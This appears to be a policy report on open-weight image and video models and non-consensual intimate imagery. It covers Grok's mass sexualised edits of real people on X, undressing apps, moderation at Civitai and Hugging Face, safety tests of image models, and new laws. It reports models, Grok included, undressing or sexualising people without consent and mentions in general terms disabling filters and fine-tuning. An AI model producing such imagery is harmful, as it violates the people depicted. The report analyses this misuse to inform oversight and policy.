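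Kamachee and colleagues put the peak at 7,751 sexualised images an hour. The figure comes from Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher who downloaded every image Grok posted during one hour of each day and ran a program to detect nudity or undress. NBC News' *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash* reported her count for Wednesday 7 January, which was 16.4% higher than Monday's. Because she sampled only one hour a day, she could easily have missed a busier hour.

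The table compares it with three other counts. The hourly averages for the two longest periods are calculated from their totals.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Total | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | One hour, 7 January | Nudity or undress, detected by software | 7,751 | 7,751 |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 160,000 | About 6,700 |
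| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women, classified by two AI models with manual checks | At least 1.8 million | About 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 | Just over 3 million | About 11,400 |

The New York Times count implies an average higher than the supposed peak of "up to 7,751 an hour", so that figure should not be read as a maximum. The definitions differ, so this doesn't show that Oh made a mistake.

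None of the counts measures consent, and some users may have asked for pictures of themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted people in swimwear as well as people in sexual positions. NBC News found that most of the sexualised pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear, though some showed clothing so transparent that the person was effectively naked. The totals therefore include many pictures milder than what people make with specialised open models.

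The Center's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children comes from 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but the Center used a broad definition, so some of the images may not meet the legal one.

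X first restricted the feature on 8 January, limiting image generation by Grok's public account to paying users. NBC News found the next morning that the flow of sexualised pictures had fallen sharply. But the separate Grok app remained free, and when NBC News tested it with photographs of a person who had agreed to take part, the app still produced images of that person in a revealing swimsuit and in sexualised situations.

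About a week later, X stopped all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company finally blocks nude image generation* reports that X also blocked generating such pictures in countries where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, while the app and website continued to make sexual content in private. Reuters later tested Grok and found that it still sexualised pictures of people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

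Regulators reacted quickly but have been slow to reach decisions. Some countries banned Grok (Landers, Cuevas and Craig, *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January and can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026), and it has not yet announced any findings on that question. Ofcom has limited powers over chatbots outside social networks, but the British privacy regulator opened a separate case in February that covers both X and xAI (Figueiredo, 2026).

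The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January to establish whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It had not decided the case by early December. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports under European law never mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of CSAM as low risk. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

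Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026. Virginia alleges that Musk's companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to Grok. SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that it promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. New Mexico has also sued, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

The episode shows that a company hosting a model can limit misuse but may be slow to do so. X sharply cut the number of images within a day once it chose to, which Stability AI could never have done with copies of Stable Diffusion on people's computers. But X could have acted on 31 December and took eight days to do so. Hosting also helps a company find individual users. In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making CSAM with Grok, which *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as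 the first such case.

Kapoor and colleagues had warned against assuming that closed models are safer without checking their safeguards. Grok shows that a model can produce a great deal of sexualised imagery of real people without its weights being published. But the scale of the misuse also came from Grok being built into a large social network, where users could request an image in one sentence and the result automatically appeared in public. The case therefore doesn't show that open weights are unimportant.

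### What powers the undressing apps?

Many abusers use undressing apps, which turn an uploaded photograph into a fake nude within minutes, and never handle a model file themselves. Kamachee and colleagues describe dozens of these apps and cite a count of 52 Telegram groups through which at least a million users could access such services.

According to Kamachee and colleagues, undressing apps run on modified versions of open-weight models. In their account, a developer publishes a model, other people specialise it for sexual content and share the result, and an app's owner builds a website around it. But Kamachee and colleagues don't identify the model behind any particular app, and the owners have little reason to disclose it.

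Open models are likely to be common among undressing apps for commercial reasons. An app that sends its customers' photographs to a hosted model can suddenly lose access if the model's developer closes its account. With open weights, the app's owner can move the same model to another server and keep control of what it produces. Open weights therefore probably help undressing apps, but this reasoning doesn't show what share of them would close without those weights.

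Some of the misuse probably would not have happened without open weights. Undressing programs existed for about five years before Stable Diffusion, though they were often less realistic. App owners could also have kept using an old program or found a hosted service with weak filters. Without open diffusion models, the apps would probably have been fewer, worse and less reliable, but they would still have existed. Police or courts could provide better evidence by recording which models they find when they seize an app's servers.

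### A new open editor in 2026

An image editor similar to FLUX.2 [klein], published in late 2026, would add far less to misuse than Stable Diffusion did in 2022. The threat is the same, but the existing tools are much better. People can already download editors that preserve a face from one photograph, along with thousands of adapters that copy real people, and some can use an undressing app instead.

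Developers now know how to suppress sexual content through a model's weights, and hosting sites and governments have taken more action against abusive models and apps. But when someone runs a model on a home computer, only the protections in its weights still apply.

Unlike most developers, Black Forest Labs tried to measure marginal risk before release. It had Cinder run the same tests on FLUX.2 and on rival open models. If people used every model exactly as released, FLUX.2's much lower violation rate would be good evidence that it added very little risk.

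People who want abusive pictures can alter the model, though, so it's more important to compare the altered versions. A new model adds risk if someone can fine-tune it into a better or more convenient tool than the altered models already available. Cinder's tests didn't cover fine-tuning, so they didn't measure this part of the risk.

How easily people can run a model could matter as much as its violation rate. FLUX 3 Image Klein can run on a home graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. If an older editor with weaker safeguards needed a much more expensive card, a new model that ran on a cheap one could give abuse tools to people who previously had none, even if it started with stronger safeguards.

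A model's marginal risk depends on whether it gives the public a new ability, not on the year of its release. When Alibaba published Wan 2.1 in February 2025, people had been able to download image generators for more than two years, but good open video generators were still rare. Wan's marginal risk for sexual video was therefore closer to Stable Diffusion's for sexual images than to that of another image editor released today.

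### Does one more open model change anything?

A developer can argue that abusers already have capable open models, so withholding another would protect nobody. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Kapoor and colleagues give it some support, concluding that no technical measure can stop people from misusing models already released. Even perfect safeguards in every future model would not disable the copies people already have.

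Whether the argument is right depends on how easy the new model is to abuse compared with the easiest existing tool. Let N(e) be the number of people willing to spend at least e minutes making an abusive picture. If the easiest existing tool takes e₀ minutes and the new one takes e₁, the number of additional people who commit abuse is

ΔN = N(e₁) − N(e₀), if e₁ < e₀, and otherwise 0

For example, suppose 1,000 people would spend an hour making an abusive picture, and 10,000 would spend ten minutes. If an existing tool takes an hour, a new one that also takes an hour adds nobody, but one that takes ten minutes adds 9,000 people. These numbers are invented, and real effort also includes money, skill and the risk of getting caught. Better quality also reduces effort, because users need fewer attempts. The formula leaves out the possibility that a new tool may lead existing abusers to make more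 pictures.

Kamachee and colleagues respond that many perpetrators are teenagers with little skill, whom a modest obstacle may stop. Their main evidence comes from online piracy, where one analysis found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined people could still find pirated copies.

Piracy is an imperfect comparison. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but there is no legal substitute for NCII of a chosen person. Search engines also control a route that most people use, so the finding applies more directly to sites that host models than to one developer among many. If nine developers publish unprotected models and a tenth doesn't, the tenth's decision may have almost no effect on how easy abuse is.

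Grok provides more direct evidence that existing tools had not satisfied the demand, even though open image generators had been available for more than three years and undressing apps were widespread. In Oh's 24-hour count, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or undressed images an hour, while the other top five websites for such content averaged 79, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Even if 79 is the average for each website, Grok produced about 17 times as many as all five together. The comparison leaves out private apps and home computers, and many of Grok's pictures were milder. It still shows that many people who had not sought out existing tools would use one that was free and built into a site they already used.

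This evidence supports the claim that ease matters, but it doesn't show that every new open model makes abuse easier. Most people would find it much harder to install an image editor at home than to reply to a post on X. An open editor is more likely to increase abuse indirectly, by giving app owners a better or cheaper model to build on.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that the first widely used release shapes what people build afterwards. Most of the models that Wang, Xu and Lin found advertised for prohibited uses came from Stable Diffusion families published by 2023. But uploads of deepfake models jumped when FLUX.1 came out, even though people already had Stable Diffusion, so habits can change.

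Stability AI's filtering of Stable Diffusion 2 may not have reduced total abuse, because people who wanted sexual content could keep using version 1. Safeguards in a new model can prevent abuse from increasing without reversing the harm from earlier releases.

The argument that existing models already allow the same misuse is reasonable for an editing model that is no more capable than the alternatives and no easier or cheaper to abuse, even after fine-tuning. It fails for the first open model with an important new ability, and for one that makes an existing ability much more convenient. The developer should have to show which case applies, because pointing to other models isn't enough.

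Comparing each new model with the worst existing one also allows small increases in risk to add up. Suppose every developer may publish a model that is up to 5% easier to abuse than the worst one available, because 5% seems negligible. After ten such releases, the worst model could be 63% easier to abuse than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), though each developer could truthfully say that it had added little. A rule that forbids any increase would prevent this, but it would still let every developer copy the weakest safeguards available.

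There is little sign so far that safeguards against sexual content have weakened in open image models. Friedrich and colleagues found no rise in nudity across successive models, but they tested the models as released, so their results can't show whether newer ones have become easier to alter.

Black Forest Labs' published chart compares models with the worst one, Hunyuan Image 3.0, so a future model could be several times more vulnerable than FLUX.2 and still look safe. A developer could prevent this by publishing the actual violation rates and comparing each new model with its own previous release and the best-protected rival, as well as the worst.

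## What can hosting sites and laws do after a release?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other organisations have to do most of the work of limiting abuse. They can't delete the copies on people's home computers, but they can make abusive tools harder to find and less profitable, and governments can punish the people who make or use them.

### From the weights to a finished picture

Kamachee and colleagues describe the route from an open-weight model to an undressing app as a supply chain. In it, hosting sites such as Hugging Face connect the developer with people who adapt its model to make sexual content. Those people upload their versions, which others may download and alter again. The resulting pictures spread through social networks and messaging groups.

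Many people modify and use models, but there are few developers and few large hosting sites, so Kamachee and colleagues see developers and hosting sites as the bottlenecks. A hosting site has less control than a developer deciding whether to publish, because anyone who has saved a model file can upload it elsewhere.

| Stage | Who can interrupt it | How | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
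| Original weights | Developer, hosting site | Stop offering the file | Copies people already have |
| Adapters and altered models | Hosting site | Search for banned models and remove them | Copies on other sites |
| Demos and apps | Hosting site, cloud provider, app store, search engine, payment company | Filter requests, or refuse to serve the app | Owners who switch to another provider |
| Generation at home | Police | Prosecute after a complaint or a search | Pictures that nobody reports |
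| Finished pictures | Social networks | Remove pictures and block copies | New pictures from the same model |

GitHub hosted many early tools for making sexual fakes, and in 2023 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, drew attention to several of them. Most sharing has since moved from GitHub to Civitai and Hugging Face.

### Civitai bans models of real people

Pressure from payment companies led Civitai to remove its deepfake models. The site sells a virtual currency, Buzz, which users spend to generate pictures. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, Civitai first demonetised content showing real people and made that content harder to find. It also banned depictions of self-harm and certain fetishes.

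These changes weren't enough for Civitai to keep its card payments. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site had to suspend them from 23 May 2025, so users could no longer buy Buzz or start new memberships. The same month, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness, citing both payment companies and new rules in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Because Civitai faced both pressures at once, the case doesn't show whether the law alone would have led to the ban.

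Payment companies can act faster than a court, and across borders. But no legislature decides what they object to, and their pressure on Civitai also led it to remove material that depicted no real people and may have been lawful.

Civitai gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models. Other users had been organising an archive through the chat service Discord since earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that its policies would have to change. By July they had copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Many uploaders moved to a competing site, which soon announced its own restrictions on depicting celebrities, also because of payment companies. Civitai could have made copying harder by removing the models before explaining why, but that would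 have been unfair to someone who had uploaded a model of themselves.

Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent, but it was slow to enforce them. Kamachee and colleagues cite reports that some models that broke the rules stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. Some depicted celebrities who were children in the source pictures. Even after Hugging Face removed a batch, people could still find others.

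Nobody seems to have counted the deepfake models available across all sites before and after Civitai's ban, but existing figures give a rough upper limit on how much the supply fell. Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" at the end of 2024, and 5,000 is about 15% of that, so the ban would have cut the public supply by about 85% if no other copies had stayed public. The real fall was probably smaller, because some models moved to the competing site and a separate website archives Civitai's content to get around its moderation. Use may have fallen less than supply if the archivists saved the most popular models first.

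In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven words that often appear in the names of abusive models and got more than 29,000 results. Some of the words, such as "realistic", are also common in the names of harmless models, and there is no earlier count to compare this with.

Removal time matters because it determines how many banned models are online at any moment. If users upload λ banned models a day and each stays up for T days, the number online settles at

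N = λ · T

A strict policy does little if the site takes months to apply it. Civitai gained about 44 celebrity models a day through the end of 2024. At that rate, a site that took five months to remove each one would have about 6,600 online, while a site that took two days would have about 88. Five months was one of Hugging Face's slow cases, not its average, and people might upload fewer models to a site that removed them quickly.

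### The audit of Hugging Face

AI Forensics, a European research group that investigates online platforms, audited Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. By July the site held more than 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces, which are small web apps that let visitors try a model in their browser. Hugging Face supplies the computing power for these demos, so an open-weight model in a Space runs on a server where someone could filter the requests.

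*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) examined whether apps on Hugging Face Spaces moderate what users generate. The study collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each, and used a language model to read the source code of those that make pictures or video. Only 3% checked the finished result, typically with the filter that Stability AI supplied with Stable Diffusion. None checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The language model may have made mistakes. The true share with some protection is probably higher than 3%, because a Space's code doesn't reveal protection that runs elsewhere, such as on an outside service it calls.

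Missing filters would matter less if the models themselves did not produce abusive images. The researchers asked each of the nine leading models behind the image-editing Spaces to undress the person in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied. One request per model is limited evidence, and the other two might have complied with different wording. But the researchers had not disguised the request or altered the models, so the result suggests that popular image-editing models do not yet normally have effective suppression of the kind Black Forest Labs describes.

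To find out what people ask for, the researchers ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week. The Spaces recorded what users submitted and returned an error message instead of a picture. Removing duplicates left 1,081 submissions in 33 languages. Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 classified them, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

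| Type of request | Published share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where the person is a woman | 95% of those 655 | 622 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable individual | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

About 61% of all submissions were therefore attempts to undress or sexualise someone in a picture. Few of the people shown were famous, which suggests counts of celebrity adapters miss much of the problem. An image-editing model needs only one photograph, so a user can target a classmate without training and uploading a model of them.

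The percentages are shares of requests rather than of people. The researchers kept no record of accounts or addresses, so someone who reworded a request after each error message could be counted many times. They also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people, or whether those people had consented.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound on the explicit use of such Spaces because they had not advertised theirs for sexual content, but the share could be lower on an established editor. A new, free one with no visible filter may attract people whom other services have refused. The figure also doesn't apply to the rest of Hugging Face, where most models don't edit pictures.

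AI Forensics told Hugging Face about the findings before publishing them and included some of its feedback. Hugging Face does not appear to have replied publicly.

On 5 August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the project's web page, reports that the prototype identified Spaces (apps hosted on Hugging Face) that could make it. The announcement doesn't give the number of Spaces tested or the rate of false alarms, so it shows that automatic checking is possible but not how well it works. If the prototype is reliable, Hugging Face could test every new image editor before making it public instead of waiting for complaints.

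### The European ban

European law now puts some pressure on companies that offer AI undressing tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on these systems to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market, breaks the ban by offering a system intended to produce such material. A provider of a general-purpose system can also break it if the system foreseeably and repeatably produces such material "without requiring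 significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The regulation's introductory text gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering, and letting people report abuse. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The text also says that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images.

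For images of adults, the ban covers less than many people would call sexualised. It excludes cartoons, nudes of invented people and realistic pictures with the intimate parts covered. It therefore wouldn't cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January.

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €700,000.

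Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU just after its ban on AI nudification began, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). A day or so is too little time to judge the law, but the sites' owners had known the date for months. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is also questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the apps reach users through their platforms. App stores and search engines may be better places to intervene than the websites, which can easily move.

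### What does the ban mean for someone who publishes weights?

The ban applies to AI systems, and a file of weights may not count as one. Under the AI Act, a model generally becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, written for a Swedish digital-rights site, Alexandersson (2026) considers it unclear whether distributing weights alone falls under the ban. But he thinks that someone who makes an adapter for undressing people becomes the provider of a banned system and is not allowed to share the file on platforms available in the EU. This is an advocate's reading, and its weak point is that an adapter is even less of a complete system than the model it modifies.

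Developers shouldn't rely on the distinction between a model and a system. The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not cover prohibited practices. The Act's introductory text also mentions open-source releases when it discusses how providers should respond to misuse, so lawmakers apparently expected the ban to reach some of them. Many developers, including Black Forest Labs with [klein], publish working code along with the weights, and the two together look more like a system than the weights alone.

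If an open release does count as a system, much depends on what "significant technical modification" means. The seven editors that complied with AI Forensics' request did so without any modification. Switching off a separate content filter takes little effort, so a developer whose only safeguard is an optional filter would struggle to argue that this safeguard is adequate.

Fine-tuning is harder to classify. Training a new undressing adapter could well count as significant, but loading a published one probably would not. If courts look at what each user has to do, a well-protected model could come under the ban once good undressing adapters are available, even though its developer has changed nothing. If they look at what the person who trained the adapter had to do, the ban would mostly affect models that are easy to abuse as released.

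A provider must also have measures to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A developer that has published weights can release a better version and ask hosting sites to remove abusive adapters, but it can't repair the copies people already have.

The introductory text calls only for corrective measures that are reasonable for each system, given how the provider released it. This could mean that a developer has fewer duties once it gives up control, which would reward the riskier form of release. It could also mean that a developer that can't repair its safeguards later must make them stronger beforehand. The second interpretation makes more sense, because the safeguards have to prevent abuse "reliably" however the system is released. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft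 guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. The final version may settle the question.

The regulation also forbids using an AI system to make such material. This rule applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people using AI for personal, non-professional activities. It is therefore doubtful that, as Alexandersson concludes, anyone who digitally undresses another person in a picture on a home computer now breaks EU law directly. He is probably right that national criminal law will usually deal with private individuals. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe a 2024 EU directive that requires member states to punish people who make sexual fakes and then make them available to the public. Someone who makes a fake and keeps it private may therefore escape punishment in some countries.

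Hosting sites have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Broadly, a site can become liable for illegal content if it knows about the content and doesn't remove it promptly. If an undressing adapter is illegal, a delay of nearly five months after a complaint would be hard to defend.

Alexandersson fears that companies will block too much, because software can't check for consent and the fines are large. A cautious company might refuse every nude edit of a photograph, including those the subject wants. That would be a loss, but a small one compared with the harm that undressing tools do. He also warns that people may turn to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad. Determined users probably will, but training a strong new model is expensive, and companies that can afford it often want European customers.

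### American, British and Chinese rules

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers images rather than the tools that make them. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic computer-generated fakes. Since May 2026, websites and apps that mainly carry users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

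A woman who finds a fake of herself on a social network can use this law to have it taken down, but not to make Hugging Face delete an adapter trained on her face, because an adapter isn't a picture. If someone uses the adapter to make another fake, she has to send another request, since the new picture isn't an identical copy of the first. The Act also doesn't prohibit making a fake of an adult and keeping it private.

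British law applies to people who make tools that create or share fake intimate images. The Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (15 October 2026), covers the new offences in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. These add to the separate offence for generators made for child sexual abuse.

The obvious target of these offences is the owner of an undressing app. Someone who trains an undressing adapter at home and uploads it may also be a target, depending on whether a court treats an adapter as a generator. Police seem unlikely to use the offences against the developer of a general-purpose editor who made a serious effort to prevent abuse. An anonymous app owner in another country will remain hard to prosecute.

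China's draft export controls of October 2026 could affect future open video models but would leave existing ones available. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies and exempts anything already public through open-source releases. People outside China could therefore keep downloading Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo. The draft also does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so Alibaba could keep selling Wan 3.0 abroad as a hosted service.

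If the final list covers video generators, a Chinese developer would need a licence to publish the weights of a new one, although the draft offers a simplified procedure for open-source exports. Hosting the model instead would avoid the licence, which would give developers one more reason to keep their best models closed. Alibaba released Wan 2.5 as a hosted service about a year before the draft, so the draft can't be why it stopped publishing its main video models.

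## Is it defensible to open weaker models and withhold stronger ones?

A safety case for capability-gated openness needs four premises:

1. People can do more harm with more capable image and video models.
2. Developers can control hosted models better than downloaded ones.
3. Open models support research, competition, privacy and local use, and weaker models are good enough to provide most of these benefits.
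4. Withholding the strongest models gives everyone else time to prepare before equally strong open models appear.

If all four are true, a developer has good reason to publish its weaker models and keep its stronger ones hosted. Black Forest Labs and Alibaba do roughly this, but the reasons they give are mostly about customers and price, so neither has made this case in full.

### Does danger rise with capability?

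A particular kind of abuse becomes practical once models reach a certain level of ability. Call that level c*, and call the levels of the best open model and the withheld model c_open and c_hosted. Withholding the stronger model prevents that abuse only if

c_open < c* ≤ c_hosted

Withholding a stronger model prevents a given kind of abuse only if that model has reached c*, the level of ability the abuse requires, and open models have not. This is a simplification, since ability isn't a single number and a better model can make existing abuse easier or more convincing.

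Open still-image models could produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) by September 2022. An abuser needs a model that can depict nudity convincingly and keep a real person's face recognisable. Stable Diffusion could do both once DreamBooth let people teach it a face from a few photographs. Later improvements in lettering, lighting and resolution raise a model's Elo rating but add little to these two abilities.

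Black Forest Labs published violation rates alongside Elo ratings for the models Cinder tested. FLUX.2 ranked among the most capable open-weight families but had less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open models. When models are used as released, safety training seems to affect violations more than general quality does. A rule based only on quality would rank FLUX.2 as more dangerous than any weaker model, even one that produced ten times as many violations.

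Greater capability does add danger in some areas, most clearly in video. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) saw a surge in AI-generated child sexual abuse videos in 2025. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) says that realistic video is now commonplace and that offenders increasingly combine it with generated sound. A developer that withheld the first good video generator could have prevented abuse that weaker models couldn't support.

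Better editing also puts more people at risk. According to the IWF, training an adapter to copy a specific child can take as few as 20 to 30 pictures. An editing model needs only one, so someone can use it to target a pupil who appears online in a single school photograph.

The same report describes how single applications now do what used to require several tools, which reduces the skill an abuser needs. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) quotes an offender who was pleased at how few restrictions one model had and looked forward to its editing version. One comment can't show what offenders generally want, but this person cared about missing safeguards and editing, neither of which a quality ranking measures.

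### Models that understand more

Some newer generators are multimodal language models, which handle language and pictures in one system and follow complicated instructions better. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared five of these models with two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version.

The researchers collected 1,184 prompts likely to produce sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful or political images. With any separate filters turned off, each model made ten pictures from each prompt, for a total of 82,880. An OpenAI moderation program then classified the pictures. It had agreed with human judges on 89.2% of a sample of 400.

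The table gives results for four of the models. The unsafe shares come from 30 long, detailed prompts. The damaged shares come from a separate test with 50 prompts from an anonymous message board.

| Model | Type | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe pictures that passed an added filter | Damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Diffusion | 28.0% | 19.0% | 80.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | Diffusion | 20.0% | 15.0% | 66.0% |
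| TokenFlow | Multimodal | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Janus Pro | Multimodal | 61.3% | 44.3% | 0% |

The diffusion models often failed to interpret complicated prompts and produced garbled shapes or stray text. The moderation program rated 99.4% of these failed images as safe. The models failed about as often on harmless versions of the same prompts, so a safeguard didn't cause the failures.

This can make a poor model look safe. If d is the share of pictures that are damaged and q is the share of intact pictures that are unsafe, the unsafe share of all pictures is roughly

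U = (1 − d) · q

Suppose 5% of a model's pictures are unsafe and 80% are damaged. Then q, the share of intact pictures that are unsafe, is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. A model that followed the prompts better would lose the accidental protection that damage provides, even if its developer had been just as careful.

The study therefore supports the first premise for unsafe pictures in general, but it is much weaker evidence about NCII. No test started from a photograph of a real person, and someone who wants a sexual picture can write a short, simple prompt that an older model understands. TokenFlow could not make explicit pictures, although its overall unsafe share was higher than that of either diffusion model. A model can evidently get better at understanding language without becoming able to depict sex.

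Leng and colleagues repeated the classification with a second program and reported the same trend. On the long prompts, however, the multimodal model Janus scored 31.3%, below both Stable Diffusion models (38.3% and 33.7%). The second program agreed with human judges only 73.5% of the time, so the original results deserve more weight.

A model that understands prompts better can also be misused by more people. When the researchers translated the long prompts into Chinese, neither diffusion model produced any unsafe pictures, but 19.7% of Janus Pro's pictures were unsafe, as were 24.3% of those from VILA-U, another multimodal model. But all five multimodal models are open, so withholding a stronger one would not take this ability away from anyone.

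### Are withheld models better controlled?

Leng and colleagues also tested OpenAI's hosted DALL-E 2. The second program counted 1.0% of DALL-E 2's results on the long prompts as unsafe, compared with 35.0% for the open FLUX.1 [schnell]. The researchers attribute DALL-E 2's low score largely to OpenAI's filters, which rejected many requests before the model made a picture. Filtered training data probably helped too, but a developer can control a hosted model well.

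A developer that can restrict misuse of its hosted model may not choose to. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues found that xAI's hosted Grok was only 0.58 times as prominent on sexual Reddit forums as on general ones, even though xAI allowed sexual videos. Weeks later, Grok's users were making millions of sexualised pictures of real people. The second premise is true of what a developer can do, but a policy needs a way to ensure that the developer does it.

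Hosted models are also hard for outsiders to check. Researchers could count Grok's pictures because its account posted them publicly on X, but they couldn't count those made in the private app. A company that withholds a model on safety grounds should therefore publish its violation figures, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 2's early users.

Even perfect control of the strongest models would not stop people from using older open-weight ones. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

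### Do weaker open models provide the benefits?

In a speech to G7 leaders in June 2026, Robin Rombach, the chief executive of Black Forest Labs, argued for openness. He predicted that visual models would soon be critical economic infrastructure (Black Forest Labs, *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation*, 2026). If he is right, businesses and governments that cannot run such models themselves will have to rent them from a handful of companies, on those companies' terms.

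Rombach acknowledged that people can use open image, video and audio models to make deeply harmful content, and that developers may struggle to withdraw a model after release. He asked governments to help with safety tools, evaluation standards and targeted laws. He also warned that suppressing open technology would leave everyone dependent on a few suppliers.

The following month, a group of companies made a similar case for AI in general in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models without training their own, let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one provider, and let outside researchers look for faults. Black Forest Labs was among the first signatories. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter,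 reports more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Google, OpenAI and Runway.

Google, OpenAI and Runway all offer their leading image or video generators only as hosted services. That doesn't contradict the letter, which asks governments to avoid premature restrictions on open models but doesn't ask every company to publish everything.

Weaker open models provide some of these benefits well. A hospital that needs to keep its images private can often use a small model. Safety researchers learned much of what they know about data filtering and concept suppression from earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. Leng and colleagues could examine models without their filters because those models were open.

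Competition is harder to preserve when developers release only their weaker models. A business that can download only the second-best model still has to rent the best one from one of a few companies, which is the dependence Rombach warned about. His argument also supports publishing stronger models, so a developer that accepts it needs another reason to withhold its flagship.

The signatories' safety argument is about cybersecurity. They say attackers will have advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Even if this is true, the argument doesn't apply to sexual imagery, which the letter never mentions, because downloading a better image generator wouldn't let a woman stop a colleague from making a fake of her.

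Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, agrees that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But he doubts that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and he wants tests to settle such questions before release.

### Does delay give defenders enough time?

Withheld models don't stay ahead for long. Less than 11 months after launching FLUX.2 [pro], Black Forest Labs released an open model that it rated higher. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, though those estimates cover AI in general.

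Several defences have taken longer than this.

| Defence | Began | Reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing CSAM from LAION-5B, the image collection behind Stable Diffusion | Collection introduced in March 2022 | Cleaned version in August 2024 | 29 months |
| A British offence covering image generators made for child sexual abuse | Announced in February 2025 | Still before Parliament in March 2026 | Over a year |
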